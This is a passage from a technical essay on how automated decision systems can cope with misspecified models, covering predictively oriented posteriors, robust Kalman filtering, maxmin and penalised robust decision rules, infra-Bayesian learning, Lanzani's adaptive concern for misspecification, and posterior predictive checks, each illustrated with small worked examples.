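McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, argue that certainty is the wrong response when no hypothesis can explain the data. They give an example from cosmology, where the standard model predicts an expansion rate for the universe that contradicts direct measurements. More measurements of the same kind would not make scientists more confident in the best-fitting version of the model.

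Their alternative scores the combined forecast instead of the separate hypotheses. Ordinary Bayes charges a candidate $q$ the average misfit of its hypotheses,

$$\sum_H q(H)\,[-\ln P(x \mid H)],$$

for each observation $x$. The predictively oriented posterior charges it the misfit of their average,

$$-\ln \sum_H q(H)\,P(x \mid H).$$

It adds the same cost for distance from the prior, and a learning rate balances the two. Other scores can replace the logarithm.

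With ordinary Bayes, the average misfit is lowest when all the weight is on the closest hypothesis, so the posterior concentrates on it as data accumulate. With the new cost, a mixture can do better than any of its members. For the coin system, the best mixture gives the 45% hypothesis two thirds of the weight and the 90% hypothesis one third. Its forecast for heads is exactly 60%, so the system bets on heads permanently. If the true rate were 45% or 30%, all the weight would go to the 45% hypothesis, as under Bayes' rule, because no mixture of the two would come closer.

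McLatchie and colleagues prove that this pattern is general, given some conditions on the score, the prior and the data. If the model is right, the new posterior predicts almost as well as a Gibbs posterior that uses the same score. If some mixture of hypotheses predicts better than any single hypothesis, the new posterior eventually predicts strictly better than the Gibbs posterior. If a mixture matches the truth exactly, the new posterior's forecasts converge on the truth. In one of their simulations, a regression coefficient was 2 for about half of the data and −2 for the rest. The new posterior could represent both values, whereas a Gibbs posterior concentrates on a single value.

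An average of bad hypotheses can predict well. SafeBayes avoids such averages because its users want a good individual hypothesis, such as the right regression curve, whereas McLatchie and colleagues look for them because they want a good forecast. Grünwald and van Ommen themselves say that ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score of the forecasts. A designer therefore has to know whether the system's decisions rely on an individual hypothesis or on the forecast.

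The new posterior is harder to compute because it has no explicit formula, and the system generally has to go back to all its data when a new observation arrives. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximation that standard sampling software can handle. It replaces the model with an equally weighted mixture of $m$ copies, each with its own parameters, and the approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. With the logarithmic score, the approximation is a tempered posterior for this larger model, so a defender of ordinary Bayes could fairly argue that much of the improvement comes from enlarging the model.

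### A filter that notices surprises

Vehicles and robots often track their position with a Kalman filter, which stores its belief state as a bell curve whose width represents uncertainty. At each step, the filter moves the curve according to a model of the motion, then shifts it towards the new reading by an amount that depends on the width. In the standard version, the width depends only on the model, so even a long series of surprising readings doesn't widen the curve.

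*Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) replaces the Kalman filter's update with a predictively oriented one. It approximates the result with a bell curve, so the filter doesn't need to store old readings. It also uses the same scale for both penalties, which leaves no learning rate to set.

Suppose a filter estimates that an object is at position 0, with a variance of 0.1, and its readings have a variance of 1. The object has jumped to position 5, the filter's motion model does not allow for jumps, and every new reading is exactly 5. After the first reading, the standard filter moves its estimate to 0.45 and lowers its variance to 0.09. The new filter moves its estimate only to 0.30, since the reading might be a mistake, but raises its variance to 0.58, so it gives later readings more weight. After five readings, its estimate is about 4.3, while the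 standard filter's is 1.7.

In Shen and colleagues' first simulation, the filter tracked an object moving in two dimensions, with 500 repetitions for each type of error. When the sensors produced occasional wild readings, a rival filter that gives such readings less weight had the smallest error. When the object's motion departed from the model, especially during sudden manoeuvres, the new filter did better.

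The second simulation was a simplified atmosphere with 60 variables. The forces driving it sometimes changed, and the filters were given no information about the changes. Two of the filters designed to resist bad readings did worse than a standard one because they kept rejecting good readings that disagreed with their outdated estimates. The museum robot that used only readings that confirmed its estimated position had the same weakness after an unrecorded move.

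These results are promising for a designer who doesn't know whether the sensors or the motion model will fail. But they come from simulations, and the filter did not guide a vehicle in any of them. It is also 10 to 20 times slower than a standard Kalman filter, and Shen and colleagues say its theoretical properties are not yet well understood.

### Beliefs or rules for choosing

A system that maximises expected utility needs probabilities, so it matters whether a new update rule still produces probabilities that something is true. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish two things statisticians call a posterior. A belief posterior is what an agent with a prior and a likelihood should believe after seeing the data. A decision posterior is a set of weights over possible actions or parameter values that balances losses on the data against distance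 from a default. They prove that a loss-based update is a belief posterior only if the loss multiplied by the learning rate is the negative log of some likelihood, apart from a term that depends only on the data.

Some tempered posteriors meet this condition. In the alarm example, a learning rate of 0.75 moves the system to a 15% chance of a fault after an alarm. Ordinary Bayes would give the same answer for an alarm that detects 83% of faults and sounds in 9.5% of normal runs. The bookmaker in the earlier example could exploit the system only because it priced its tickets with the original rates and then updated as if the rates were different. With the new rates throughout, it would be safe from him. (McAlinn and Takanashi also give a quick test, in which the exponentiated losses must add up to the same total under every hypothesis. This is too strict, since the alarm example fails it.)

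Other tempered posteriors do not meet the condition. If a bell curve's centre and width are both unknown, no likelihood gives the same posterior as a learning rate below 1. Both are unknown in the regressions of Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments.

McAlinn and Takanashi note that in a decision posterior, the prior becomes a default rule and no longer has to express anyone's beliefs. The probability of the data under the model, which Bayesians use to compare models, also loses its meaning. Adding a constant to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but can change this quantity by any factor, so two analysts with identical posteriors could report opposite conclusions about which model the data favour. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by how well they predict new data.

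The confusion could cause harm with the predictively oriented posterior, which gives the 90% hypothesis a one-third weight in the coin example. A system that read this weight as a one-third probability that the coin's rate is 90% would estimate the chance of ten heads in a row at about 12%. The true chance is about 0.6%, which the system would get if it applied the weights afresh to each toss. The first estimate is about twenty times too high because the weights describe the mixture that best predicts single tosses, not beliefs about a fixed rate.

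Supporters of the new rules can reply that an ordinary posterior isn't a belief either if the designer knows the likelihood is false. Nobody believes that the coin's rate must be 45% or 90%. McAlinn and Takanashi agree that decision posteriors can be coherent in their own way, and show that a few requirements lead to the Gibbs form. One of these is that unrelated problems should not affect each other's answers, which they warn may be unreasonable for ranking problems, networks and dependent time series. Many automated systems work with dependent time series.

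I think the objection is right that not every such output should be called a belief, so designers have to justify the outputs by how well they perform on the particular decision. The outputs may still be good guides to action.

### Who sets the loss and its scale

A likelihood has a natural scale because probabilities must add up to one, but a loss has no natural scale. If a designer measures temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, every squared-error loss is 3.24 times as large. The Gibbs posterior then becomes more concentrated, as if the learning rate had been multiplied by 3.24, although the thermometers and the temperatures are the same. With most losses, the designer must therefore choose a learning rate that corrects for the scale.

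Jewson notes that a single learning rate generally can't give the right uncertainty for every parameter at once. A rate that makes the intervals wide enough for one parameter may make them too wide for another. Some newer methods therefore adjust the shape of the posterior as well as its overall spread.

A designer could abuse these choices by trying several losses and keeping the one that gives a convenient answer. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend that anyone using these methods report the loss, its units, the learning rate and how they chose that rate. Ordinary Bayes leaves less room for this abuse, but it has a similar problem because designers also choose likelihoods, often for convenience.

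### The cost when the model was right

Any rule that gives the data less weight wastes some of it when the model is correct. If a system has a correct model and plenty of data, a learning rate of one half makes its nominal 95% intervals about 1.4 times as wide as they need to be, so they cover the truth 99.4% of the time. In the thermometer example, if all the errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more readings than the average to be equally accurate.

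Methods that choose the rate from data reduce this disadvantage. In the mildest version of Wu and Martin's regression test, SafeBayes chose an average rate of about 0.92. A rate slightly below 1 can help even when the model is correct, if it has infinitely many parameters. Walker and Nils Lid Hjort showed in 2001 that with any rate below 1, the posterior is guaranteed to converge on the truth under weaker conditions on the prior than Bayes' rule needs, because the lower rate keeps the posterior from following the data too closely.

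Wide intervals can themselves cause losses in a system that issues warnings. In the alarm example with its original stopping cost of 10, if the model is right, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the system's estimated probability of a fault after an alarm from 27% to about 8%. This is below the 10% break-even point, so the system would keep running after every alarm and lose an average of 2 per run instead of 0.87. If the alarm actually sounds in 20% of normal runs, the same change would be an improvement, because the true chance of a fault after an alarm is 8.4%, also below break-even.

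## Choosing actions that hold up if the model is wrong

Changing the posterior applies the same correction to every decision, but model errors matter much more for some decisions than for others. Economists and control engineers have therefore developed rules that keep the ordinary posterior and add caution when choosing an action. Under these rules, the system rates each action by how well it does across a range of distributions, not only the one implied by the posterior.

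In a hypothetical example, an automated system can proceed with a task or stop to ask its operator. Proceeding has a utility of 10 if it succeeds and −50 if it fails, and the system estimates the chance of failure at 5%. Asking always has a utility of 4. The expected utility of proceeding is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so the system proceeds. This is the right choice as long as the true chance of failure is below 10%.

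### The worst case in a set

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent that can't settle on one distribution and holds a set $C$ of them. The agent rates each act $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the set,

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,U(f(s)),$$

and chooses the act with the highest rating. This is the maxmin rule. Unlike Savage's agent, a maxmin agent may prefer a mixture of two equally good acts to either one, because each can do well where the other does badly.

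If the set contains every chance of failure from 2% to 8%, the worst case for proceeding is 10 − 60 × 0.08 = 5.2, and the system proceeds. If the set extends to 15%, the worst case is 1, and the system asks. The rule gives a 15% chance of failure full weight if it is in the set and no weight if it is just outside, regardless of how well it fits the evidence.

### A penalty for distance

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced this sharp boundary with a penalty, adapting an idea from control theory. Their rule starts from a single distribution $q$ and considers every alternative $p$, but adds a charge for its KL divergence from $q$. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give the rule and its exponential form:

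$$V(f) = \min_p \Big\{\sum_s p(s)\,U(f(s)) + \lambda\,D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\} = -\lambda \ln \sum_s q(s)\,e^{-U(f(s))/\lambda}.$$

The worst-case distribution is found by multiplying the model's probability for each state by $e^{-U(f(s))/\lambda}$ and rescaling, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes. A large $\lambda$ penalizes such shifts heavily, so it represents trust in the model. The table applies the formula to the action of proceeding.

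| Penalty parameter $\lambda$ | Worst-case chance of failure | Expected utility in that case | Penalty | Robust value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5% | 7 | 0 | 7 | Proceed |
| 100 | 8.8% | 4.75 | 1.22 | 5.97 | Proceed |
| 20 | 51% | −20.83 | 17.43 | −3.40 | Ask |

Asking is worth 4 at every $\lambda$, because its payoff doesn't depend on the model. The system switches from proceeding to asking when $\lambda$ falls below about 44.

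With a single distribution $q$, the exponential formula ranks acts exactly as expected utility would if each utility $U$ were replaced by $-e^{-U/\lambda}$, so the system behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that is more averse to risk. A defender of expected utility can therefore object that nothing has changed, but $\lambda$ and the utilities depend on different facts. If the model starts to predict badly, a designer has a reason to lower $\lambda$, while a failed task is still as bad as before.

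### Doubt within the model and doubt about it

A system may not know which of its hypotheses is true, and may also suspect that none is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate these doubts by giving the system a set $Q$ of structured models, which somebody has reasons to propose. All other distributions are unstructured and serve only to test how much a decision depends on the structured models. With the KL penalty, the system calculates the exponential formula for each structured model and takes the lowest value.

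Suppose $Q$ contains two models, one giving a 5% chance of failure and the other 8%. If the system assumes that one of them is right, the worst-case value of proceeding is 5.2, so it proceeds. If it has only the 5% model but allows for it being wrong, with $\lambda = 100$, the value is 5.97 and it still proceeds. If it has both models and allows for both being wrong, with the same $\lambda$, the value falls to 3.63, so it asks.

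The axioms concern two rankings of acts. The first, a dominance ranking, contains the comparisons that the system could defend to others, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The second determines what the system actually chooses, so it must cover every pair. Four axioms connect these rankings to each other and to $Q$:

- If one act dominates another, the system's choices rank it at least as high.
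- If an uncertain act does not dominate a sure payoff, the system's choices rank the sure payoff at least as high.
- If every structured model makes two acts certain to have the same outcome, the dominance ranking treats them as equal.
- A distribution is a structured model, or a mixture of structured models, exactly when the system always rejects an act in favour of any sure payoff that would be better if that distribution were true.

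Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that these axioms, with some standard conditions on each ranking, hold exactly when the system maximises a penalised worst case of this kind. The penalty may use distances other than KL divergence. In the example with both doubts, proceeding beats asking under the 5% model but not under the 8% model, so neither act dominates. Under the second axiom, the system should then ask.

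Proceeding has a higher expected utility than asking under both structured models, at 7 and 5.2. A system that always chose the action ranked higher under every structured model would make no allowance for misspecification. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, among rules of this form, only maxmin over the structured models always chooses that action. Maxmin therefore allows for uncertainty about which structured model is correct but assumes that one of them is.

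In the published version, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) stress that doubt about the model requires weakening another standard axiom, under which dividing every payoff by the same positive number never changes a choice. With $\lambda$ at 20, the example system asks. If every payoff were a tenth as large, proceeding would have a robust value of 0.65 and asking 0.4, so the system would proceed. The switch makes sense if an error in the model matters more when more is at stake, but it also means $\lambda$ has to be set in the same units as the payoffs.

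A more worrying consequence of the third axiom is that the system ignores any event to which every structured model gives zero probability. This holds at any $\lambda$, because the KL penalty for giving such an event positive probability is infinite. For example, if no model includes the possibility that proceeding will destroy the building, the penalised worst case doesn't include it either. The rule therefore protects only against wrong probabilities for outcomes that at least one model includes.

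### How large the neighbourhood should be

The most common objection is that somebody has to choose the set or the penalty, and that choice can determine the decision. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) acknowledge in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that allowing too many kinds of error may leave little of value to say about the decision.

In 2016, the statisticians James Watson and Chris Holmes proposed calculating an action's expected loss under the worst distribution within a given KL divergence of the model, then repeating the calculation with larger divergences. A designer can then see how wrong the model would have to be to change the choice of action. In the proceed-or-ask example, the choice changes when the chance of failure reaches 10%, a KL divergence of only 0.021 from the model's 5%.

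Records of past runs help to judge whether such an error is plausible. If the true chance were 10%, the evidence would typically take about 145 runs to favour 10% over 5% by 20 to 1, so a system with fifty relevant records can't rule out 10%. The same calculation can test a choice of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 100$, the worst case is a failure rate of 8.8%, which would typically take about 245 runs to detect by this standard. With $\lambda = 20$, the worst case is 51%, which would show up within about four runs. If fifty recent runs had a failure rate near 5%, a $\lambda$ of 20 would be hard to defend unless conditions had changed.

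Another approach, used in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, derives the set from the posterior, so the set shrinks as the posterior concentrates. When the model is right, this makes the choice of set much less arbitrary. But the set can also shrink around a false hypothesis, as it would around 45% for the earlier coin system. The paper's separate penalty for misspecification can guard against this, but someone must still choose the size of the penalty.

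### Sticking to a plan

Maxmin has another difficulty when evidence arrives between planning and acting. Suppose a broken machine has exactly one of three faults. Fault A causes a third of breakdowns, and faults B and C cause the rest in unknown proportions. A repair robot can carry either a part that fixes A or a part that fixes B. Restarting the machine fixes C, whichever part the robot carries.

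With the part for B, the robot succeeds in two thirds of cases whatever the proportions. With the part for A, it might succeed in only one third, because C might never occur. A robot that follows maxmin therefore chooses the part for B.

A test then rules out fault C. If the robot updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, the chance of A is at least one third, but the chance of B could be zero. A robot using maxmin would now choose the part for A. Always switching at this point would lower the robot's guaranteed success rate from two thirds to one third under its original set of distributions.

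Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of distributions, changes the update to prevent this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each distribution carries an extra number. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the update adds the reward that the distribution had expected from them to this number instead of discarding it. In the repair example, each distribution's number includes the expected reward from cases of fault C that a restart would have fixed. The part for B still scores two thirds under every distribution, while the part for A can still score as little as one third, so the robot keeps to its plan.

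Its choice now depends partly on what would have happened if the machine had a fault that has already been ruled out. Someone who thinks that only possibilities that are still open should affect a decision will object to this as much as to the inconsistency it removes. The penalised rule avoids the problem if it has a single distribution $q$ and a fixed $\lambda$, because it is then equivalent to maximising expected utility with different utilities.

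### Guarantees without a complete hypothesis

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted guarantees for a learning agent whose hypotheses don't include a full description of its environment. Agents in the physical world are usually in this situation, because the world is far more complex than they are.

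Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, set out a version of this approach in which each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for every action. In each round, the outcome may follow any distribution in the set for the chosen action, and which one it follows may depend on everything the agent has done so far. For example, a robot might have exact probabilities for how objects move when it pushes them, but only a set of distributions for how people behave. The guarantees assume that at least one hypothesis is true, which requires only that the outcome in every round follows some distribution in that hypothesis's set for the chosen action.

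Suppose one hypothesis in the proceed-or-ask example puts the chance of failure between 2% and 8% in every round, and another puts it between 2% and 30%. Suppose also that the actual chance varies from 3% to 7% for reasons nobody has modelled. Both hypotheses are then true. Under the first, proceeding guarantees 5.2 per round, and under the second, asking guarantees 4. An agent with low regret against both must eventually earn an average of about 5.2 or more, even if it never learns why the chance of failure varies.

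Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees, rather than against the best action in hindsight. They cite a proof that, in some problems of this type, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. Under their weaker standard, they prove that total regret can grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, in two families of problems, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The first is a robust form of bandit problem, where they improve on a bound from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The second is a task with a limited number of situations and actions, which the agent repeats many times. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can match its bound for the repeated task is an open question.

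These results weaken the assumption that the model contains the truth, but they don't remove it. A designer could make the assumption hold automatically by including a hypothesis that allows anything to happen. If that were the only true hypothesis, though, the agent would be guaranteed only the 4 it gets from asking. The guarantee is higher only if someone has found a narrower set of possibilities that the environment stays within.

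### The price of caution

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two options. One gives a reward of 1 in 70% of rounds, and the other gives the same reward in 30%. In "risky" worlds, the option that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The agent used ordinary probabilities for which option gave the reward more often, but considered the worst case for whether the world was safe or risky.

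When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% of worlds to be risky. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Each mistake in this case added 0.4 to regret, so these medians correspond to 99 wrong choices for the infra-Bayesian agent and one for the Bayesian agent.

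The experiment shows the trade-off clearly, but it does not test misspecification, because the Bayesian's model included the risky worlds and its error was a bad prior. With the correct prior, a Bayesian that always took the option with the highest expected reward did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

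In another of their tests, one option pays with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the other between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second, even if the first keeps paying more. They defend this by arguing that an opponent could make the first option look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent chose it. That is a good reason for caution against an opponent, but if the payoffs come from a machine with a stable failure rate, the agent is ignoring useful evidence.

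### Trust that depends on the fit

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, answers the charge of excessive caution by setting $\lambda$ from the evidence. His agent updates its hypotheses by Bayes' rule and averages their robust values using the posterior. It also compares its best-fitting hypothesis with the best fit from a much wider set of distributions, and sets $1/\lambda$ to the average gap in log-likelihood per round, divided by a constant $c$. The agent stays cautious if the model keeps fitting badly, but if the model fits well, the gap approaches zero and the agent maximises expected utility.

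One of Lanzani's examples has the same true rate of 60% as the earlier coin system, but the hypotheses are 40% and 90%, and the agent can also decline to bet. An expected utility maximiser again ends up betting on tails at a loss. For Lanzani's agent, the gap settles at about 0.081, which makes it decline to bet if $c$ is below 0.2.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable $c$, the agent's long-run average reward under his rule is never much below what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, and is close to the best possible when the model is nearly right. The main condition is that the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does, which rules out many of the problems in which actions select the evidence. He also shows that in some problems the rule loses one of these properties if $1/\lambda$ grows faster or more slowly than the average gap. No single value of $c$ suits every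 decision, which Lanzani connects to Watson and Holmes's principle that the effect of misspecification depends on the context.

Caution can also increase the agent's error. Lanzani considers a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices. The buyer already bids too little, and doubts about the model can lower the bid further, because a bid of zero has a guaranteed payoff. In other cases, the same doubts reduce the error, as when a firm overproduces because it ignores its own effect on prices.

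An agent that knows its model may be wrong may still never settle on one action. In Lanzani's main application, a central bank's model omits the fact that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. The model fits the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank's trust in it grows until the bank tries the aggressive policy. The model fits those results badly, so the bank's trust falls and it returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani proves that if $c$ is small enough, the bank never settles on either policy. Nyarko's monopolist cycled because its beliefs kept changing, but the bank can cycle even with fixed beliefs, because its trust in the model rises and falls.

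The proceed-or-ask system can do the same. Suppose its model fixes the chance of failure at 5%, the true chance is 12%, and $c$ is 1. Each round of proceeding adds an average of 0.038 to the gap in log-likelihood. If the system always proceeded, $\lambda$ would fall to about 27, but the system starts asking when $\lambda$ drops below the switching point of 44. Rounds in which it asks add nothing to the gap but still count in the average, so $\lambda$ rises until the system proceeds again. In the long run, it proceeds in about 61% of rounds and loses an average of 0.73 per round compared with always asking. An expected utility maximiser with the same model would always proceed and lose an average of 1.2 per round.

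Lanzani points out that when a single hypothesis fits best, an agent in such a cycle comes to rate the actions it alternates between almost equally, so it has little incentive to break the cycle. But those ratings still rely on the wrong model. The example system could do better by averaging the gap only over the rounds in which it proceeded. The average would then stay near 0.038 however often the system asked, so the system would keep asking.

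## Testing the model and adding missing hypotheses

Lanzani's agent tracks how badly its model fits, but it responds only by becoming more cautious. A statistician who found the same misfit would normally look for a better model. Bayes' rule only updates beliefs within a model. George Box, and later Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, argued that Bayesian methods work best when the statistician also tests the model against the data and replaces or enlarges it if it fails.

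### Estimation and criticism

A prior and a likelihood together give a joint probability for the data $y$ and the parameters $\theta$, which splits into two factors:

$$P(y,\theta) = P(\theta \mid y)\,P(y).$$

*Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) uses the posterior $P(\theta \mid y)$ to estimate $\theta$ and $P(y)$, the probability of the data under the whole model, to criticize the model. Ordinary updating uses $P(y)$ only as the divisor that normalizes the posterior.

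According to Box (1982), Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation and can help compare two or more models, but it can't do the most essential part of criticizing a model. The posterior takes the observed data as given, so judging whether those data are surprising requires comparing them with other data the model could have produced.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, contrast the statistician with a "Bayesian agent", an idealised updater that now often exists as software. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The statistician who wrote the hypotheses doesn't share that certainty, and so has to check the agent's work as an employer checks an employee's. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this position falsificationist Bayesianism, after Karl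 Popper's view that scientists should try hard to refute their own theories.

Gelman and Shalizi's main example concerns income and voting in the United States. The first model let states differ in their overall support for Republicans but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of survey data against the fitted curves showed that the effect varied. A larger model that let it vary revealed a much wider gap in voting between rich and poor in Mississippi than in Connecticut. After the 2008 election that model failed too, especially for separate ethnic groups, so the researchers let the curves bend. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

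Many Bayesians object that testing a model without a rival hypothesis does not fit their framework, and that one should instead compare the posterior probabilities of explicit alternatives. Gelman and Shalizi reply that physicists around 1900 knew something was wrong with Newtonian physics, from evidence such as the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. This argument is even stronger for a machine, because it can slow down or call its operator as soon as a check fails, before anyone knows what is wrong with the model.

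### Simulated data

The usual test is a posterior predictive check. The system fits its model, uses the fitted model to simulate many new datasets $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same size, and compares them with the real one. The simulated data follow the distribution

$$P(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \sum_H P(y^{\text{rep}} \mid H)\,P(H \mid y).$$

The designer picks a summary $T$ that would be large if the model had a particular fault, and counts how often $T(y^{\text{rep}})$ is at least as large as $T(y)$. If this almost never happens, the model is unlikely to produce data like the real data.

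Whether a check finds a problem can depend on the choice of $T$. Suppose the invented alarm system learns its rate of false alarms, starting with every rate equally probable. In a hundred normal runs it records 20 alarms, in two unbroken streaks of ten. A check on the total cannot find a problem, because the system fitted its rate to that total. But the model fails a check on the longest streak, since fewer than one simulated record in 10,000 contains a streak of ten. The alarms are not independent, and a designer who looks for the reason may discover that a technician has been testing the alarm for ten runs at a time.

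White and colleagues give a case in which a graph is enough to show that the model is wrong. They fitted a straight line to noisy points from a sine wave. Someone who doesn't know the true curve can still detect the problem, because the stated intervals miss too many points and the errors are lopsided.

A model that fails a check does not always need repair. If the true rate of false alarms is 5.5% and the model fixes it at 5%, then 40,000 normal runs will contain about 200 more false alarms than the model predicts, a difference of over four standard deviations. But stopping after an alarm remains the right choice for any false-alarm rate up to about 16.5%. Box (1976) warned against worrying about a model's minor errors when it has serious ones, and for a decision-making system, a serious error is one that changes what the system should do.

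Checks can also give wrong results. A designer who runs twenty independent checks at the 5% level will find at least one failure in 64% of correct models. A check that uses the same data the model was fitted to tends to be too lenient, as Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*. Holding back some data for testing avoids this, if the system has enough.

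### A filter that grows sure of a wrong position

A tracking system can test its model continuously by comparing each new reading with a forecast. In a hypothetical example, a Kalman filter's model treats an object as stationary, but the object moves 0.1 metres between readings. The measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre. With no prior information, the filter's estimate is the average of all its readings, so it falls further and further behind the object.

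| Readings so far | True position (m) | Average estimate (m) | Average error (m) | Standard deviation the filter reports (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.50 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 40.00 | 20.05 | 19.95 | 0.05 |

Engineers call this divergence. The filter gives each new reading less weight than the one before, so after 100 readings it barely responds to evidence that its estimate is 5 metres off.

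The evidence is easy to find in the filter's prediction errors. The monitor takes the difference between each reading and the filter's forecast, divides it by the standard deviation the filter predicts for that difference, and squares the result. In a correct filter, these squares average about 1. In this filter, the average over the latest ten readings typically reaches about 3 by the 33rd reading. A correct filter would produce an average that high in only about one in a thousand ten-reading stretches. By then, the filter's estimate is off by 1.6 metres, while its reported standard deviation is 0.17 metres.

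A designer could add random jumps of about 0.22 metres between readings to the filter's model of the object's motion. The filter would then keep giving new readings a weight of about 0.2. Its estimate would keep trailing the object by 0.4 metres, but it would report a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, which roughly covers the error. The designer could instead add an unknown constant speed to the model. After 100 readings, the filter would have no systematic lag and would report a correct standard deviation of 0.2 metres, twice what the original filter reported.

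### Comparing two posteriors

Someone still has to choose what to check, and the right choice may not be obvious in a complicated model. Liu and colleagues propose a more automatic test that compares the ordinary posterior with the predictively oriented one, which stays spread out if a mixture of hypotheses predicts better than any single hypothesis. If the model is right, the two posteriors' forecasts should converge, so a lasting difference is a sign of misspecification.

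The test measures the average distance between the two sets of forecasts. It then simulates new datasets from the fitted model, computes both posteriors for each, and records how far apart the forecasts are when the model is correct. The model fails if the distance for the real data is larger than nearly all the simulated distances.

In Liu and colleagues' simulated regressions, the wrong models gave distances far outside the simulated range. The test was more powerful with more data and less powerful when more parameters had to be estimated.

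They also tried the idea on a simulated survey of underground rock. Sixteen sensors recorded 256 travel times of seismic waves, and the model estimated the wave speed in each of 441 cells. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions, but differed clearly when it had the wrong ones. With the wrong positions, the ordinary posterior was overconfident about the rock near the sensors. The full test would have taken too much computation, so the researchers only compared the two posteriors by eye, which takes about twice as much computation as the ordinary posterior alone.

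The method gives the designer a usable forecast as soon as the model fails, but it doesn't identify which part of the model is wrong. The theory behind its error rate so far covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and it relies on a condition that nobody has yet verified.

The method can also miss errors that no mixture can fix. With the earlier coin system, the comparison misses the error if the true rate of heads is 30%, because both posteriors then forecast 45%, although it reveals the error if the true rate is 60%. Counting heads would reveal the error in the 30% case, since a coin with a 45% chance of heads gives 30 or fewer heads in a hundred tosses only about 0.2% of the time.

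### "Something else" as a hypothesis

A committed Bayesian might try to use Bayes' rule itself to test the model, by adding a hypothesis, "something else", with a small prior. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this catch-all hypothesis in 1970. If the named hypotheses fit the data badly, the probability of the catch-all should rise, and the system would detect that its model is inadequate.

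A catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed hypotheses is true, is hard to use because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data if the catch-all is true. That probability is an average over all the hypotheses nobody has thought of, weighted by priors that nobody has assigned. The philosopher Wesley Salmon remarked in 1990 that finding this probability would require predicting the future history of science.

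Suppose the designer of the coin system gives the catch-all hypothesis a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between heads rates of 45% and 90%. The coin then lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The catch-all's posterior is 20% if it means that all sequences of tosses are equally probable, 65% if it means a heads rate of 60%, and about 0.005% if it means a rate of 80%. Gelman and Shalizi argue that even if someone could calculate the catch-all's likelihood, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

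The system also can't use the catch-all to decide how to act. To calculate the expected utility of a bet, it needs the chance of heads if "something else" is true, and nobody can supply that number either. Salmon suggested comparing the named hypotheses only with one another, which leaves the catch-all out of the calculation. This is enough to rank scientific theories, but a system that must decide whether to stop a machine needs an actual probability of a fault.

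### Revising beliefs when a hypothesis is new

Once somebody thinks of the missing hypothesis, the system has to assign it some probability. Conditioning on evidence can't do this, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses already in the model. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which reduces the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion, so their ratios stay fixed.

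In the original alarm example, the odds of a fault against an ordinary false alarm are 18 to 49 after the alarm sounds. Suppose the system then learns of a third explanation, that a technician is testing the alarm on a machine with no fault. If it gives the test a probability of 40%, reverse Bayesianism puts the fault at 16% and the ordinary false alarm at 44%, and the system still stops the machine. If it gives the test more than about 63%, the fault drops below the 10% break-even point and the system should let the machine run. The rule fixes the ratio between the old explanations but not the probability of the new one, and the decision here depends on that probability.

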